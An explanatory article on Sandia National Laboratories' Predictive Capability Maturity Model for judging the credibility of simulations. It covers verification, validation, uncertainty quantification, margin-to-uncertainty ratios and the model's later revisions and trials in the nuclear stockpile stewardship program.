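# Sandia's Predictive Capability Maturity Model: judging computer simulations and machine learning models

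## Why did Sandia need a way to judge computer simulations?

Sandia National Laboratories, in Albuquerque, New Mexico, engineers the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons. Its staff use a table called the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) to score how thoroughly someone has checked a computer simulation before anyone bases a decision on it. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) introduced the table, and later Sandia researchers adapted it to models that learn from data. Sandia needed the table because the people responsible for the weapons have to know how the weapons would behave in a crash, a fire or a burst of radiation, but can't learn all of this from tests. They can run some of those tests freely, others only once or twice, and a few not at all, so they have to calculate the rest.

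### Vouching for weapons without exploding them

The United States stopped its nuclear test explosions in 1992, but it kept the weapons and still had to confirm that they were safe and would work. In 1993 Congress and the President told the Department of Energy to set up what became the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which relies on computer models, records of old tests, and experiments too small to start a nuclear chain reaction. According to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, the director of each weapons laboratory (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) now writes to the Secretary of Energy every year to say whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing to keep it so.

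The moratorium became less certain in the autumn of 2025, when President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. According to *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025), later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. The underground experiment in Nevada that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) announced on September 30, 2026 used chemical explosives.

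Sandia is better placed to test its work than the other two laboratories. It is responsible for the non-nuclear components of every US nuclear weapon and for fitting thousands of parts together into a working system, according to *QASPR* in Sandia Lab News, its staff newspaper. No moratorium covers bench tests of a firing circuit, and the National Academies note that engineers can fully test control systems and electronics. Sandia also tests whole systems. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Sandia engineers had used rockets to drive a prototype weapons truck, loaded with mock warheads, into a barrier. This was the second and last full-scale crash in the program. Two crashes cannot cover every speed, angle and obstacle, and the test's leader said his team would use the data to build a simulation of many other crashes.

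So in practice, what is called "fully testable" can't always be fully tested. *Introduction to Verification, Validation (V&V), Uncertainty Quantification (UQ), and Credibility Processes* (Eckert, 2020), a course for Sandia staff, gives four reasons: rules forbid some radiation tests, crash tests cost too much, burning fuel and propellant pollutes, and the yearly inspections have few units to spare. *V&V/UQ Activities to Help Support Computational Simulation Credibility* (Witkowski, 2016) adds that sometimes no test can reach the conditions in the specification.

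### The reactor that closed

A warhead must keep working even if another warhead, the enemy's or one's own, explodes nearby and showers it with fast neutrons. The neutrons knock atoms out of place inside transistors, which reduces their gain, the factor by which they amplify a current. Designers can allow for the loss if they know how large it will be. For decades they checked their circuits in the Sandia Pulsed Reactor, a test facility that is no longer available. According to *Modeling & Uncertainty Quantification of Electronic Devices within Radiation Environments* (Castro, 2007), the reactor's last version delivered 5 × 10^14 neutrons per square centimeter in 76 millionths of a second.

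The reactor ran on highly enriched uranium, which was expensive to guard and worried security officials after the attacks of September 2001. The Energy Department shut the reactor down in September 2006. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sun sets on Sandia Pulsed Reactor* reports that operators ran it 563 times in its last nine months, partly to gather data for the project that would replace it.

That project, the Qualification Alternative to the Sandia Pulsed Reactor (QASPR), had begun in 2005. None of Sandia's remaining machines did the same job as the closed reactor. Its Annular Core Research Reactor causes heavy damage, but in a long pulse. Its ion beams cause heavy damage in a short pulse, but can hit only a few transistors at a time. The QASPR team planned to measure devices in such facilities and simulate the same experiments with a chain of codes, running from the radiation through the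 defects in the silicon to the transistor and the circuit. The team would then use any systematic mismatch between measurement and simulation to correct its prediction for the closed reactor, and attach an uncertainty to the result. Castro estimated that there were 150 to 200 uncertain parameters for a device. He warned against giving each one a cautious range and running them all through the codes, because the resulting range might be too wide to be useful.

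In March 2008 NNSA's *QASPR's Successful "Blind" Best Estimate Plus Uncertainty Predictions vs. Experimental Data* (2008) announced that the team had predicted the results of tests from the reactor's last period without using those results. This is a good kind of evidence, though the announcement gives no figure for how close the predictions came. It also depended on the reactor having run. A transistor designed after 2006 has no such record, and the nearest substitute is a similar reactor outside Sandia, which the project also used. (Sandia later tried out a revised PCMM on QASPR.)

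### From faster computers to evidence

Three programs paid for QASPR, according to Sandia Lab News. One funded much of the experimental work, another funded the new radiation-hardened electronics, and the program that develops simulation for the weapons laboratories funded the modeling. NNSA (2023) traces the simulation program to the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), which the government set up in the mid-1990s to preserve the deterrent after the Cold War. In 1996 Sandia and Intel installed ASCI Red, the initiative's first machine and the first computer to reach a trillion operations a second (Sandia Lab News, 2024). In June 1999 Congress's auditors at the GAO published *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999). The initiative became the Advanced Simulation and Computing Program in fiscal 2002.

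A faster computer lets an engineer solve more detailed equations, but the equations may still be wrong, or the code may solve them incorrectly. ASCI therefore started a verification and validation program in 1999. *Analyst-to-Analyst Variability in Simulation-Based Prediction* (Glickman and Romero, 2017) explains that this was needed because every model departs from reality somewhere, and people who base serious decisions on a model need to know where and by how much.

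Other fields had already developed formal ways to judge simulations. Oberkampf and his co-authors point to the very large risk studies for nuclear reactors and for underground stores of nuclear waste, such as the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. In their view, those studies proved that an analysis can withstand hostile technical review only if the analysts have dealt formally with software quality, numerical error, comparison with experiment and uncertainty together. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published a guide for fluid dynamics simulations in 1998, and ASCI's successor adopted the guide's definitions of verification and validation.

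Even so, old habits of judging simulations persisted. Oberkampf and colleagues had heard people argue that a simulation with more detailed physics must predict better, a claim they "flatly reject", and that a certain scientist's results were beyond question. Eckert's course lists similar arguments, including fifty years' experience, the biggest computer available and a presentation with a cool video. Some of these have value, such as an analyst's experience, but none of them yields an estimate of the error.

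### What there is to check

Before checking anything, a team has to decide which physics matters. Sandia uses a Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT), in which experts rank each physical effect as high, medium or low in importance, and rank how well the mathematics, the code and the experimental comparisons cover it. The table marks gaps by color. An important effect with poor experimental support is red, while an unimportant one is green however poor its support. Rider, Witkowski and Mousseau, in *UQ's Role in Modeling and Simulation Planning, Credibility and Assessment*, give the table for a project on punching through a metal plate. Two entries started red: the tearing of the metal, and the assumption that the plate did not slip in its clamp. The experimenters inspected the clamped plate after several shots, found no slipping and lowered the assumption's importance ranking,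 which turned the entry green. The team had physical evidence for this change, but the color depends on the importance ranking as much as on the evidence, so a wrong ranking can hide a gap.

*Code verification* means checking that the software correctly implements its equations and algorithms. Part of this is ordinary software engineering, such as version control and regular tests. The mathematical part compares the code's output with the known exact answer to a problem. Simulation codes divide space into a grid and time into steps, and theory predicts how quickly the error should shrink as the grid gets finer. The error is roughly a constant times h^p, where h is the grid spacing and p is the order of convergence. If halving the spacing cuts the error from 0.04 to 0.01, a factor of 4, the observed order is log2(4) = 2. The code passes this test if the theoretical order is also 2. If the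 theoretical order is 3, something is wrong, even though the answers are getting more accurate.

The test catches faults that people would miss by eye. Witkowski shows two versions of one code, with an error that shrinks in proportion to h in the first and to h squared in the second. Both approach the right answer, but the first does so much more slowly. In an example from Pilch (2006), *Measuring and Communicating Progress in Predictive Capability*, the theoretical order was 3.0. A grid of quadrilaterals gave 2.93 and one arrangement of triangles gave 2.89, both reassuringly close. A second arrangement of triangles gave 2.18, which is far enough from 3.0 to need an explanation.

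*Solution verification* checks one particular calculation, usually of a problem whose exact answer is unknown. The analyst repeats the calculation on finer grids and estimates the error from how much the result changes. In another invented example, a second-order code gives a peak temperature of 280 degrees on one grid and 286 on a grid twice as fine. Halving the grid spacing should remove three quarters of the error. If that three quarters is 6 degrees, the original error was about 8 degrees and the exact solution is near 288. Oberkampf and colleagues also include human error in solution verification. Even careful people have many chances to enter something wrong in an analysis with dozens of design files, hundreds of materials and thousands of welds.

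All of this could go perfectly even if the equations describe the world badly. *Validation* means measuring how well the model agrees with experiment, for its intended use. *Calibration* means adjusting the model's parameters until it fits measured data. The two are easy to confuse because both can produce a graph with a curve running near some points. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, so one can make it pass exactly through any two measurements, whether or not the real relation is a straight line. A third measurement that wasn't used in the fitting can show that it isn't.

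Pilch describes an older practice of this sort, in which engineers ran a blast test, tuned the stiffness and damping of their model until it matched, and then used the model to predict the response to other conditions. He calls the tuned quantities "knobs that act as surrogates for missing or unknown physics". The tuned values compensate for the model's errors in the blast test, but there is no particular reason to expect them to cancel its errors under other conditions. QASPR therefore has a rule that the team must not validate a model with the data used to calibrate it.

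The Defense Department uses the word "validated" more broadly than the engineering societies do, which confuses even careful people. Oberkampf and colleagues explain that, in the department's sense, a validated model has been compared with a reference, has a defined range of use, and is accurate enough over that range. The reference can be an experiment, another code, or expert opinion. Calling a model validated in this sense therefore claims more than it would under the engineering societies' definition, but the evidence can be weaker. Oberkampf and colleagues use "validation" only for the comparison with experiment. They treat prediction under untested conditions as uncertainty quantification, and they leave the people running the project to decide whether the model is accurate enough. Suppose a thermal model proves accurate to 5 degrees in tests at 300 degrees. That completes a validation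 exercise in their sense, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate to 5 degrees at 800 degrees, or that 5 degrees is good enough.

*Uncertainty quantification* (UQ) means identifying the sources of uncertainty and computing their effect on a prediction. In the most common method, an analyst draws many sets of plausible inputs, runs the simulation once for each and studies the spread of the outputs. The spread can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from inherent variation, for example between one manufactured part and the next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more research can reduce it. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* gives an example of why the difference matters. If loose manufacturing makes 10 percent of devices fail, fitting two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent. If instead the devices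 are practically identical, and imperfect knowledge of a material leaves a 10 percent chance that every one of them fails, a second device does not help. A single device has a 90 percent chance of working in both cases, so a decision maker who sees only that figure cannot tell which case applies.

### Margins, and what the reviewers thought of them

The laboratories needed a way to include these results in the yearly assessment. In 2001 they began to use the quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which compares the gap between predicted and required performance (the margin, M) with the total uncertainty in both (U). For example, if a component must withstand a load of 100, a simulation predicts that it will withstand 130, and the total uncertainty is 15, then M/U is 30/15, or 2. A ratio well above 1 is grounds for confidence, and a ratio near or below 1 calls for a closer look.

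The hard part is estimating U. Suppose the analyst never refined the grid and numerical error could add another 20 to U. U is then 35, and the ratio falls to about 0.86, even though the component and the prediction haven't changed. The National Academies' example, a detonator that needs 100 volts and gets 150, avoids this problem because engineers can test many detonators and measure the variation. When both M and U come from a simulation, the ratio is no more trustworthy than the simulation.

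In 2006 Congress was considering a new warhead that the laboratories would have to certify without a nuclear test, and it asked for an outside review of their method, QMU. A committee of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, did the review in 2007 and 2008 and reported it in *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009). The committee called QMU "a sound and valuable framework" and wanted the laboratories to use it more. It liked the attention to uncertainty as well as margin, and it thought the ratio of margin to uncertainty was most useful for following one weapon as it ages. In its summary the committee accepted that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if the design was close enough to tested ones. It also asked them to find ways of quantifying "closeness", which suggests that no one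 yet had a way to do so.

The committee found that one or a few ratios cannot convey all the information an assessment needs, and that the laboratories had no common definition of U, so it might stand for one standard deviation or two. The laboratories had put most of their effort into varying the inputs of codes, on the unstated assumption that an imperfect code still gets the effects of those variations right. Errors from the grid were "not estimated in practice", so people could mistake a numerical error for an error in the physics, or the reverse. The codes for the nuclear explosion had four adjustable parameters in place of physics that nobody understood in detail. The committee saw no clear way to tell how accurate a simulation would be for an experiment that nobody had yet done without relying heavily on expert judgment.

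Much of this concerned Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the nuclear explosive, so it does not necessarily apply to Sandia. According to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, Sandia had applied the method to the firing systems and neutron generators of the B61 bomb, but one of its representatives described the laboratory as "one percent QMU-ized" in the summer of 2007. A senior Sandia manager said that uncertainty quantification was still a goal and not a reality.

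Sandia had begun work on the problem before the committee reported. In *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2006), Pilch, Trucano and Helton set out how QMU should apply to Sandia's decisions about the stockpile. A year later, Pilch and Trucano published the PCMM with Oberkampf. Rider and colleagues describe the PCMM as Sandia's response to calls for more care over what simulations contribute to QMU.

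## How does the Predictive Capability Maturity Model score a simulation?

An assessor using the PCMM considers one simulation effort for one stated application and scores the current state of six kinds of work from 0 to 3. The scores indicate how much work supports figures like U, the uncertainty in the ratio of margin to uncertainty, but the PCMM does not supply U itself. Oberkampf and colleagues designed the PCMM for simulations that solve partial differential equations, and they regard it as only one factor a decision maker should weigh.

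### Why the authors did not borrow an existing scale

The PCMM's developers wanted an alternative to trusting a simulation because its physics is detailed or because of who ran it. Detailed physics doesn't make up for untested code, and even a brilliant scientist can't do all the work in a large analysis. Software engineers had learned this through painful experience and come to rely on planning and managing every part of a project. In the PCMM, two of the six rows cover the fidelity of the geometry and of the physics, and none covers the analyst's skill.

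Blattnig, Green and colleagues at NASA were building a similar scale at about the same time as the Sandia group, and the two groups exchanged comments. The NASA scale, described in *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, has seven categories, one of which is the training and experience of whoever runs the simulation. Sandia's table has no such category, so a novice and a veteran with the same evidence get the same scores, although a check of the novice's input files does count as evidence.

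Oberkampf and colleagues first looked at existing scales. The best known was the Capability Maturity Model Integration, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed to rate how organizations produce software. It covers verification and validation, but it defines verification as making sure that a product meets its specification, a definition Oberkampf and colleagues found of little use for simulation. NASA's technology readiness levels run from 1, for basic principles observed and reported, to 9, for a system that has worked on real missions. These levels suit hardware, and Clay, Marburger and colleagues tried to adapt them to simulation software in *Modeling and Simulation Technology Readiness Levels* (2007). According to Oberkampf and colleagues, Clay's group concluded that the levels would need significant changes first.

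Other researchers had made scales specifically for simulation, but the authors could not tell whether a mark described the quality of the work or the quality of the results. On the "val meter" of Logan and Nitta, for example, the lowest mark means that the program completes its first time step, a middle mark means that the analysts have refined the grid enough to resolve the solution, and the highest means that the model's uncertainty is negligible. A mark may therefore describe the program, the checking or the answers, depending on how high it is. The authors preferred an interim NASA standard because its assessors rate the work before comparing the rating with what the project needs.

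### Six elements and four levels

At level 0 a team relies on individual judgment and has assessed little or nothing. At level 1 it has made some informal assessment, and at level 2 some formal assessment. Level 3 requires a formal assessment, almost all of it by independent reviewers. Each element has its own list of requirements, called descriptors, at each level. The table below gives all the descriptors for solution verification and uncertainty quantification, and only the main ones for the other elements. Sensitivity analysis, which shares a row with uncertainty quantification, means finding out which inputs affect the prediction most.

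| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Little or no geometric detail | Major components defined, with much simplification | Major and some minor components well defined | All components as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Empirical or unknown models | Some physics-based models, calibrated on related systems | Physics-based models for all important processes; significant calibration; one-way coupling | All models physics-based; minimal calibration; two-way coupling |
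| Code verification | Minimal testing | Managed code, regular tests, some benchmark comparisons | Observed order of convergence for some algorithms | Observed order of convergence for all important algorithms |
| Solution verification (all descriptors) | Judgment only; numerical error has an unknown or large effect | Qualitative estimate of numerical error in relevant quantities of interest; only the analysts check inputs and outputs | Quantitative estimate that error is small for some quantities; independent check of inputs and outputs; some peer review | Error small for all important quantities; independent reproduction of important simulations; independent peer review |
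| Model validation | Few, if any, comparisons with measurements | Comparisons not directly relevant to the application; large or unknown experimental uncertainty | Measured accuracy for some key quantities | Measured accuracy for all important quantities, under directly relevant conditions |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis (all descriptors) | Judgment only; deterministic analyses only; no treatment of uncertainty or sensitivity | Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty propagated without distinction; informal sensitivity studies; many strong assumptions | The two kinds kept apart in inputs and results; quantitative sensitivity analysis for most parameters; known effect of numerical error in the propagation; some strong assumptions; some peer review | Comprehensive treatment and proper interpretation of both kinds; comprehensive sensitivity analysis for parameters and models;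 numerical error in the propagation demonstrably small; no significant assumptions; independent peer review |

Later publications have kept these elements. Roy (2010), in *Maturity assessment of modeling and simulation*, drew most of a textbook chapter from the 2007 report, and *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) still describes the PCMM by the same six elements.

In the physics row, coupling is the effect of one physical process on another. With one-way coupling, for example, the heat of a fire changes the stress in a part. With two-way coupling, the bending of the part also changes how the heat reaches it. The authors consider which tests a model is calibrated on as well as how much calibration it needs. If two models agree equally well with experiment, but one needs calibration only on tests of single effects and the other needs it on tests of the whole system, they credit the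 first with more predictive capability. This makes sense because calibrating on the whole system can let an error in one part of the model compensate for an error in another.

For level 3 in validation, the authors also want most predictions of whole-system tests to be blind, as the QASPR team's were. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020) criticizes the PCMM for not explicitly discussing the quality and applicability of data, or scaling analysis (working out how the results of a small test carry over to a full-size system). The table does leave out scaling, but the complaint about data seems harsh, since the validation row covers both the relevance of the experiments and their uncertainty.

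Every element needs some peer review at level 2, but the 2007 report is inconsistent about who should do it. The executive summary specifies an external group, while the main text specifies an internal one, and the descriptions of the individual elements also allow an internal or informal review. The internal reading has more support, but a manager who read only the summary would think that outsiders had reviewed a level 2 simulation when perhaps none had.

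The people who assign the scores are often close to the work. Oberkampf and colleagues want each element scored by someone who knows it in detail, and they ask for its actual status, not one that would "look good" in a program review. They also leave documentation out of the scores, because documents show that evidence exists but do not make it better. This is reasonable, but anyone who is given a score of 3 for a simulation still has to ask to see the evidence.

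### Rules for giving a score

The descriptors are cumulative, so a team at level 2 must also satisfy everything under level 1. The authors allow fractional scores, in tenths, because teams in early trials often satisfied only some of the descriptors for a level. A team that has completed level 1 and half of level 2 can score 1.5.

Blattnig and colleagues give no partial credit, which can be severe. In one of their trials, a statistical study of hurricane records, the researcher assumed that the recorded tracks and wind intensities contained no error. Because of that assumption, the validation work got a 1, the lowest level on NASA's scale, although the researcher believed the rest of it reached the highest level, 4. A fractional score gives a better idea of how much a team has done, but two teams can both score 1.5 after completing different halves of level 2.

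The scores for validation and uncertainty quantification can each be at most two points above the lower of the scores for code verification and solution verification. Assessors therefore have to score the two kinds of verification first.

Validation is meant to test the equations, but analysts can only compare measurements with the numbers that a code produces. Suppose the equations give a temperature 20 degrees too low and a coarse grid adds 20 degrees. The simulation will match the experiment because the two errors cancel. To learn anything about the equations, the analysts must assume that the code is correct, that the inputs were entered correctly and that the numerical error is small. Oberkampf and colleagues found these assumptions "commonly unfounded".

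The rule is mild given how strong that reason is. With whole-number scores, it applies only when one of the verification scores is 0, and even then it just lowers a 3 to a 2. A team that has never refined its grid can still get a 2 for validation, a level the authors consider often appropriate for high-consequence systems.

### Comparing the scores with what a project needs

After the assessment, the project's staff and customers use the same descriptors to choose the level they need for each element. In one example, the assessed scores are [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0] and the required scores are [2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3], in the order of the table above. A score is marked green if it meets the requirement, yellow if it falls short by up to one level, pink if by up to two, and red if by up to three.

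| Element | Assessed | Required | Gap | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yellow |
| Physics and material model fidelity | 2 | 2 | 0 | Green |
| Code verification | 1 | 1 | 0 | Green |
| Solution verification | 0 | 2 | 2 | Pink |
| Model validation | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yellow |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | 0 | 3 | 3 | Red |

The colors don't show that the red gap, in uncertainty quantification, depends on the pink one, in solution verification. This project needs a 3 for uncertainty quantification but cannot score above 2 while solution verification is at 0. Even if the team did all the statistical work for level 3, the score would stay at 2 until the team raised solution verification to 1.

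A color also depends on the convention and on the requirement. Blattnig and colleagues use red for any gap of two levels or more, so they would color solution verification red. Code verification is green here with a score of 1, which does not require measuring the order of convergence. Managers could also turn the red cell green by lowering the required score.

Oberkampf and colleagues found that customers had trouble stating their requirements, but that trying to do so started useful conversations, especially when the customer was not paying for the simulation. They also suggest using the comparison to shift money and staff to lagging elements. Validation often lags because it depends on experiments. In the program that funded Sandia's simulations, poor coordination between experimenters and analysts was among the most common and damaging problems.

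### Pressure for a single number

Oberkampf and colleagues strongly advise against combining the six scores into one, though a manager who oversees several systems may want a shorter summary. The levels within each element have an order, but a 2 for geometry and a 2 for validation have no common unit. They liken averaging the scores to calculating a chain's strength from the average strength of its links. If five links can each hold 100 kilograms and the sixth can hold 10, the average is 85, but the chain will break under anything much heavier than 10.

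They also concede that the pressure to condense "can be irresistible". For people who give in to it, they recommend always reporting the minimum, the average and the maximum together. Their example is a system with four subsystems:

| Subsystem | Geometry | Physics | Code verification | Solution verification | Validation | UQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
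| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The 24 scores add up to 25.5, so the average is about 1.1 and the summary is [0.0, 1.1, 2.0]. The authors keep the minimum so that a decision maker will notice it and look further. That is better than an average alone, but the summary is still a poor guide to progress. If the team responsible for subsystem 2 raised both of its zeros to 1, the summary would not change, because the minimum would still be 0.0 in subsystem 1 and the average would still round to 1.1. Blattnig and colleagues would keep the ratings separate rather than use a simple average or a simple minimum.

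### Maturity, accuracy and adequacy

The PCMM score measures how thoroughly people have done and checked the work on a simulation. Oberkampf and colleagues warn against taking a rising score to mean that the predictions have become more accurate, as early users commonly did. They illustrate the difference with the scores [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0]. Suppose the team runs its simulation repeatedly with different inputs and finds that variation in the strength of welded joints has a large effect. The score for uncertainty quantification, the last of the six, rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are exactly as accurate as before, but the decision maker now has an estimate of a previously unknown uncertainty.

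A higher score can even bring bad news, because a newly measured uncertainty can push the ratio of margin to uncertainty below 1.

The PCMM's developers expect accuracy to improve in most cases as scores rise, but they don't guarantee it. For validation, they state that a higher level does not require closer agreement with experiment. A model that misses a measured temperature by 100 degrees could in principle score 3 for validation if the team had carefully measured the error in relevant experiments and independent reviewers had examined the work. Eckert, Mullins and colleagues (2019) told people learning the method that the PCMM is not "an absolute number or a score". Beghini and Mullins (2019), in *V&V Credibility*, likewise cautioned that completing 100 percent of the planned activities does not make a model 100 percent credible.

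In *Demonstrating the Improvement of Predictive Maturity of a Computational Model*, Hemez, Atamturktur and Unal (2010) instead defined predictive maturity as accuracy in predicting experiments, which in their case tested how beryllium deforms under rapid loading. They condensed it into an index between 0 and 1. The index rises as the experiments cover more of the conditions in which people will use the model, and falls as disagreement with the experiments grows or the model needs more adjustable parameters. A decision maker might well prefer this index because it tracks agreement with measurements, which the PCMM does not. But users have to choose the weights in the formula, which has no term for code or solution verification, so a numerical error that happened to cancel an error in the physics would improve the index.

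Oberkampf and colleagues leave each project to decide whether a simulation is adequate, because how accurate a prediction has to be depends on factors like the budget, the consequences of failure and the decision maker's attitude to risk. They call accuracy requirements an "ethereal and ever-changing goal". For similar reasons, they decided against Pilch's earlier proposal to base the levels on risk. Yet each column heading in their table names suitable uses, from scoping studies at level 0 to qualification or certification at level 3. A manager who sees a row of 3s under that last heading could easily conclude that the simulation is good enough to certify a weapon component, which is the judgment they meant to leave to the project.

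Solution verification is harder to reconcile with the separation between maturity and accuracy. At level 2 the numerical error has to be small for some quantities of interest, and at level 3 for all the important ones, so a higher score does require a more accurate calculation. The authors noticed this and replied that two kinds of accuracy are involved. A small numerical error means the code has solved the equations accurately, but the score does not measure how well the equations describe the world. Unless the numerical error is small, they argue, a comparison with experiment would test a mixture of physics and numerical error, and nobody could draw a conclusion from it.

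The reply explains why small numerical error matters, but not why a maturity score has to include it. NASA's scale, by Blattnig and colleagues, doesn't require the error to be small. To reach its highest level in solution verification, a team must establish rigorous bounds on the numerical error, however wide, for every result that affects a critical decision. The decision maker receives the size of the uncertainty separately. A team that measures its numerical error carefully and finds it large can therefore reach the top level on NASA's scale but not level 2 on Sandia's.

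The two fidelity rows raise a similar difficulty, which the authors' reply does not cover. Teams move up these rows mainly by building a more detailed model. Suppose a team runs its simulation with and without the bolts, finds no difference and leaves them out. The team has checked its geometry well, but the descriptor for level 3 calls for essentially no simplification. The longer description softens this by limiting the detail to scales relevant to the physics. Even so, a 3 for geometry or physics depends more on what is in the model than on how thoroughly anyone has checked it.

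## What happened when the model was put to use?

In 2013, six years after the PCMM appeared, Sandia specialists reviewed how their colleagues were using it. They found that assessments varied widely in rigor and seemed to have little effect. *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) describes some assessments in which teams of analysts, code developers and experimenters met several times to agree on scores, and others in which a single analyst quickly filled in the table. The reviewers weren't hostile to the PCMM. One of them, Trucano, had helped write the original report, and the others had worked on similar tables or taken part in assessments. They also asked some of the PCMM's most vocal skeptics for their opinions.

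The main benefit reported was that people on an assessment team talked to one another more. Assessments had changed a program or given the customer more information about a simulation's credibility in only a few areas. People who had scored a simulation as a team generally thought better of the exercise than people who had done it alone. One complaint was "this was a waste of my time, my customer trusts me", but the PCMM's developers wanted to replace that kind of trust with evidence.

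Some staff also seemed to believe that any simulation for the weapons program had to reach level 2. Hills and colleagues say this is wrong, because simulations with lower scores often give decision makers useful information. Such an unwritten rule also encourages teams to aim for a 2 everywhere instead of asking what evidence their application needs.

### What the later versions changed

Sandia had already revised the table twice. In 2008, Pilch began a second generation, which divided the six elements into 25 smaller items. For the third generation, in 2011, he and his colleagues asked assessors to judge the quality of the evidence that a team had dealt with each item. Dean Dobranich, a Sandia analyst, separately built a spreadsheet for recording the results.

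The 2013 project was supposed to improve only how people carried out assessments. The reviewers soon found that the third generation's wording was too unclear for this, sometimes even to specialists, so they wrote a fourth generation.

Under the fourth generation of PCMM, a project must meet several conditions before it is scored. The customer's requirements must be clear, and the simulation must run on available computers and have been compared with at least some measurements. The project also needs a PIRT, because the descriptors refer to the physical effects that it ranks. The assessment team must include at least one customer, analyst, developer, experimenter and PCMM specialist. Its members first agree on which elements matter to the customer. They then score the simulation separately before meeting to compare scores, which makes it harder for one confident colleague to sway the others.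 If they still disagree, they record the range of scores.

The number of elements rose from six to nine. One new element covers how well the team has defined the customer's needs, and two cover experimental data, one for calibrating material models and the other for validation. For example, a description of a validation experiment reaches level 3 only if an analyst can model the experiment from it without asking the experimenters anything. The PCMM therefore had elements for experimental data well before *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* criticized it in 2020 for neglecting data.

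The reviewers also split validation into two elements and moved physics, previously its own element, into those for validation and data. A score for physics therefore depends more on checking than it used to. Geometry remained a separate element. The reviewers also settled the confusion over peer review, at least for validation, experimental data and uncertainty, where level 2 now requires outside reviewers.

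One of the new validation items compares the application's conditions with those of the experiments. A simulation scores 1 if the application lies wholly outside the tested conditions, 2 if partly inside and 3 if entirely inside. A thermal model tested only at 300 degrees would score 1 for a fire at 800 degrees, however careful the tests were. Decision makers ought to know that more checking cannot raise this score much for an application that nobody can test.

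The reviewers removed the word "maturity" and the descriptions of suitable uses from the column headings. "Maturity Level 3", which had referred to qualification and certification, became "Level 3". They wanted people to stop reading the levels as grades, but a scale from 0 to 3 still looks like a grading scale.

Hills and colleagues also drafted an element covering the analyst's training and experience, like the one in NASA's scale, but left it out as "too hot to handle". They acknowledged that later versions would have to consider it, especially if Sandia bought analysis from outside.

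### Four trials

The reviewers trained a group of specialists for nine hours and sent them to help four projects try an intermediate version of the new table. Each project held two or three meetings.

One team was simulating the conditions a B61 bomb experiences while an aircraft carries it. The assessment exposed a gap in the team's validation plan and made its members think about which uncertainties were important. They said it was a high-quality project review. They also found the scores subjective and hard to compare between projects, and they could not tell whether a 0 meant that nobody had done anything or that nobody had done anything worthwhile. They thought formal scoring was premature when Sandia had no formal process for validation itself, and they complained that constant changes to the PCMM had put people off. Hills and colleagues accepted this last point and recommended freezing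 the fourth generation for several years.

The thermal-mechanical team, which was studying the safety of a whole weapon system when heated, provided the most direct evidence of subjectivity. Several members scored the same items using the same descriptors, and their scores differed widely. They then reached agreement "in an ad hoc fashion". If one person gives a 0 and another a 2, a compromise of 1 depends as much on the negotiation as on the evidence. The team also had trouble where its simulation handled some of the physics well and some badly, and it had little confidence in the combined scores. It suggested a separate table for every two or three physical effects, which would have added work to a process that people already wanted to simplify.

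The QASPR team, which had the most experience with the PCMM, scored its model of one type of transistor. During the team's discussions, the analysts realized they would need a more formal way of checking input and output files before using the model for qualification. The team liked the spreadsheet, although it could be overwhelming, but lost time during the assessment working out what the descriptors meant. The assessment was hardly independent, because Joseph Castro led the trial, moderated it and was one of its two PCMM specialists.

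The fourth team worked on the neutron tube, the part of a neutron generator that produces the neutrons. The team saw value in the process and said the process made no sense without the customer. But it called the PCMM too complicated, too subjective, too rigorous for the intended use and too costly to apply everywhere.

Other trials also had trouble involving customers. The B61 project's stakeholder did not have enough interest or knowledge to set target scores, and the thermal-mechanical team found that a customer might leave the choice to the simulation experts. Without independent targets, nobody can tell whether a score of 1 is a serious gap or adequate. The new customer element was a response to this problem, but it cannot ensure that customers take part.

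The teams mostly praised the discussion and criticized the scoring. This fits the defense of the PCMM that Kelly, Rider and colleagues made the same year in *I Don’t Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero*. They argue that the PCMM puts expert judgment in context, rather than replacing it, by making a team collect evidence on every part of the work. Otherwise, for example, a team that has carefully calibrated one part of a model may ignore other data and never estimate its uncertainty. The gaps that the B61 and QASPR teams found support this argument. However, the trials did not include a project that held the same meetings without the table, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the PCMM rather than from bringing analysts, experimenters and customers together.

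Pilch had asked the reviewers whether any version of the PCMM helped analysts do better analysis, and how to weigh its benefits against its cost. Hills and colleagues said both questions were "yet to be answered". The trials could not answer them because the teams recorded scores and opinions but did not compare the scores with the errors of later predictions. Sandia was nevertheless drafting guidance that recommended PCMM assessments for two weapon programs, the B61-12 and the W88 Alt, wherever simulation contributed substantially to qualification or another high-consequence decision.

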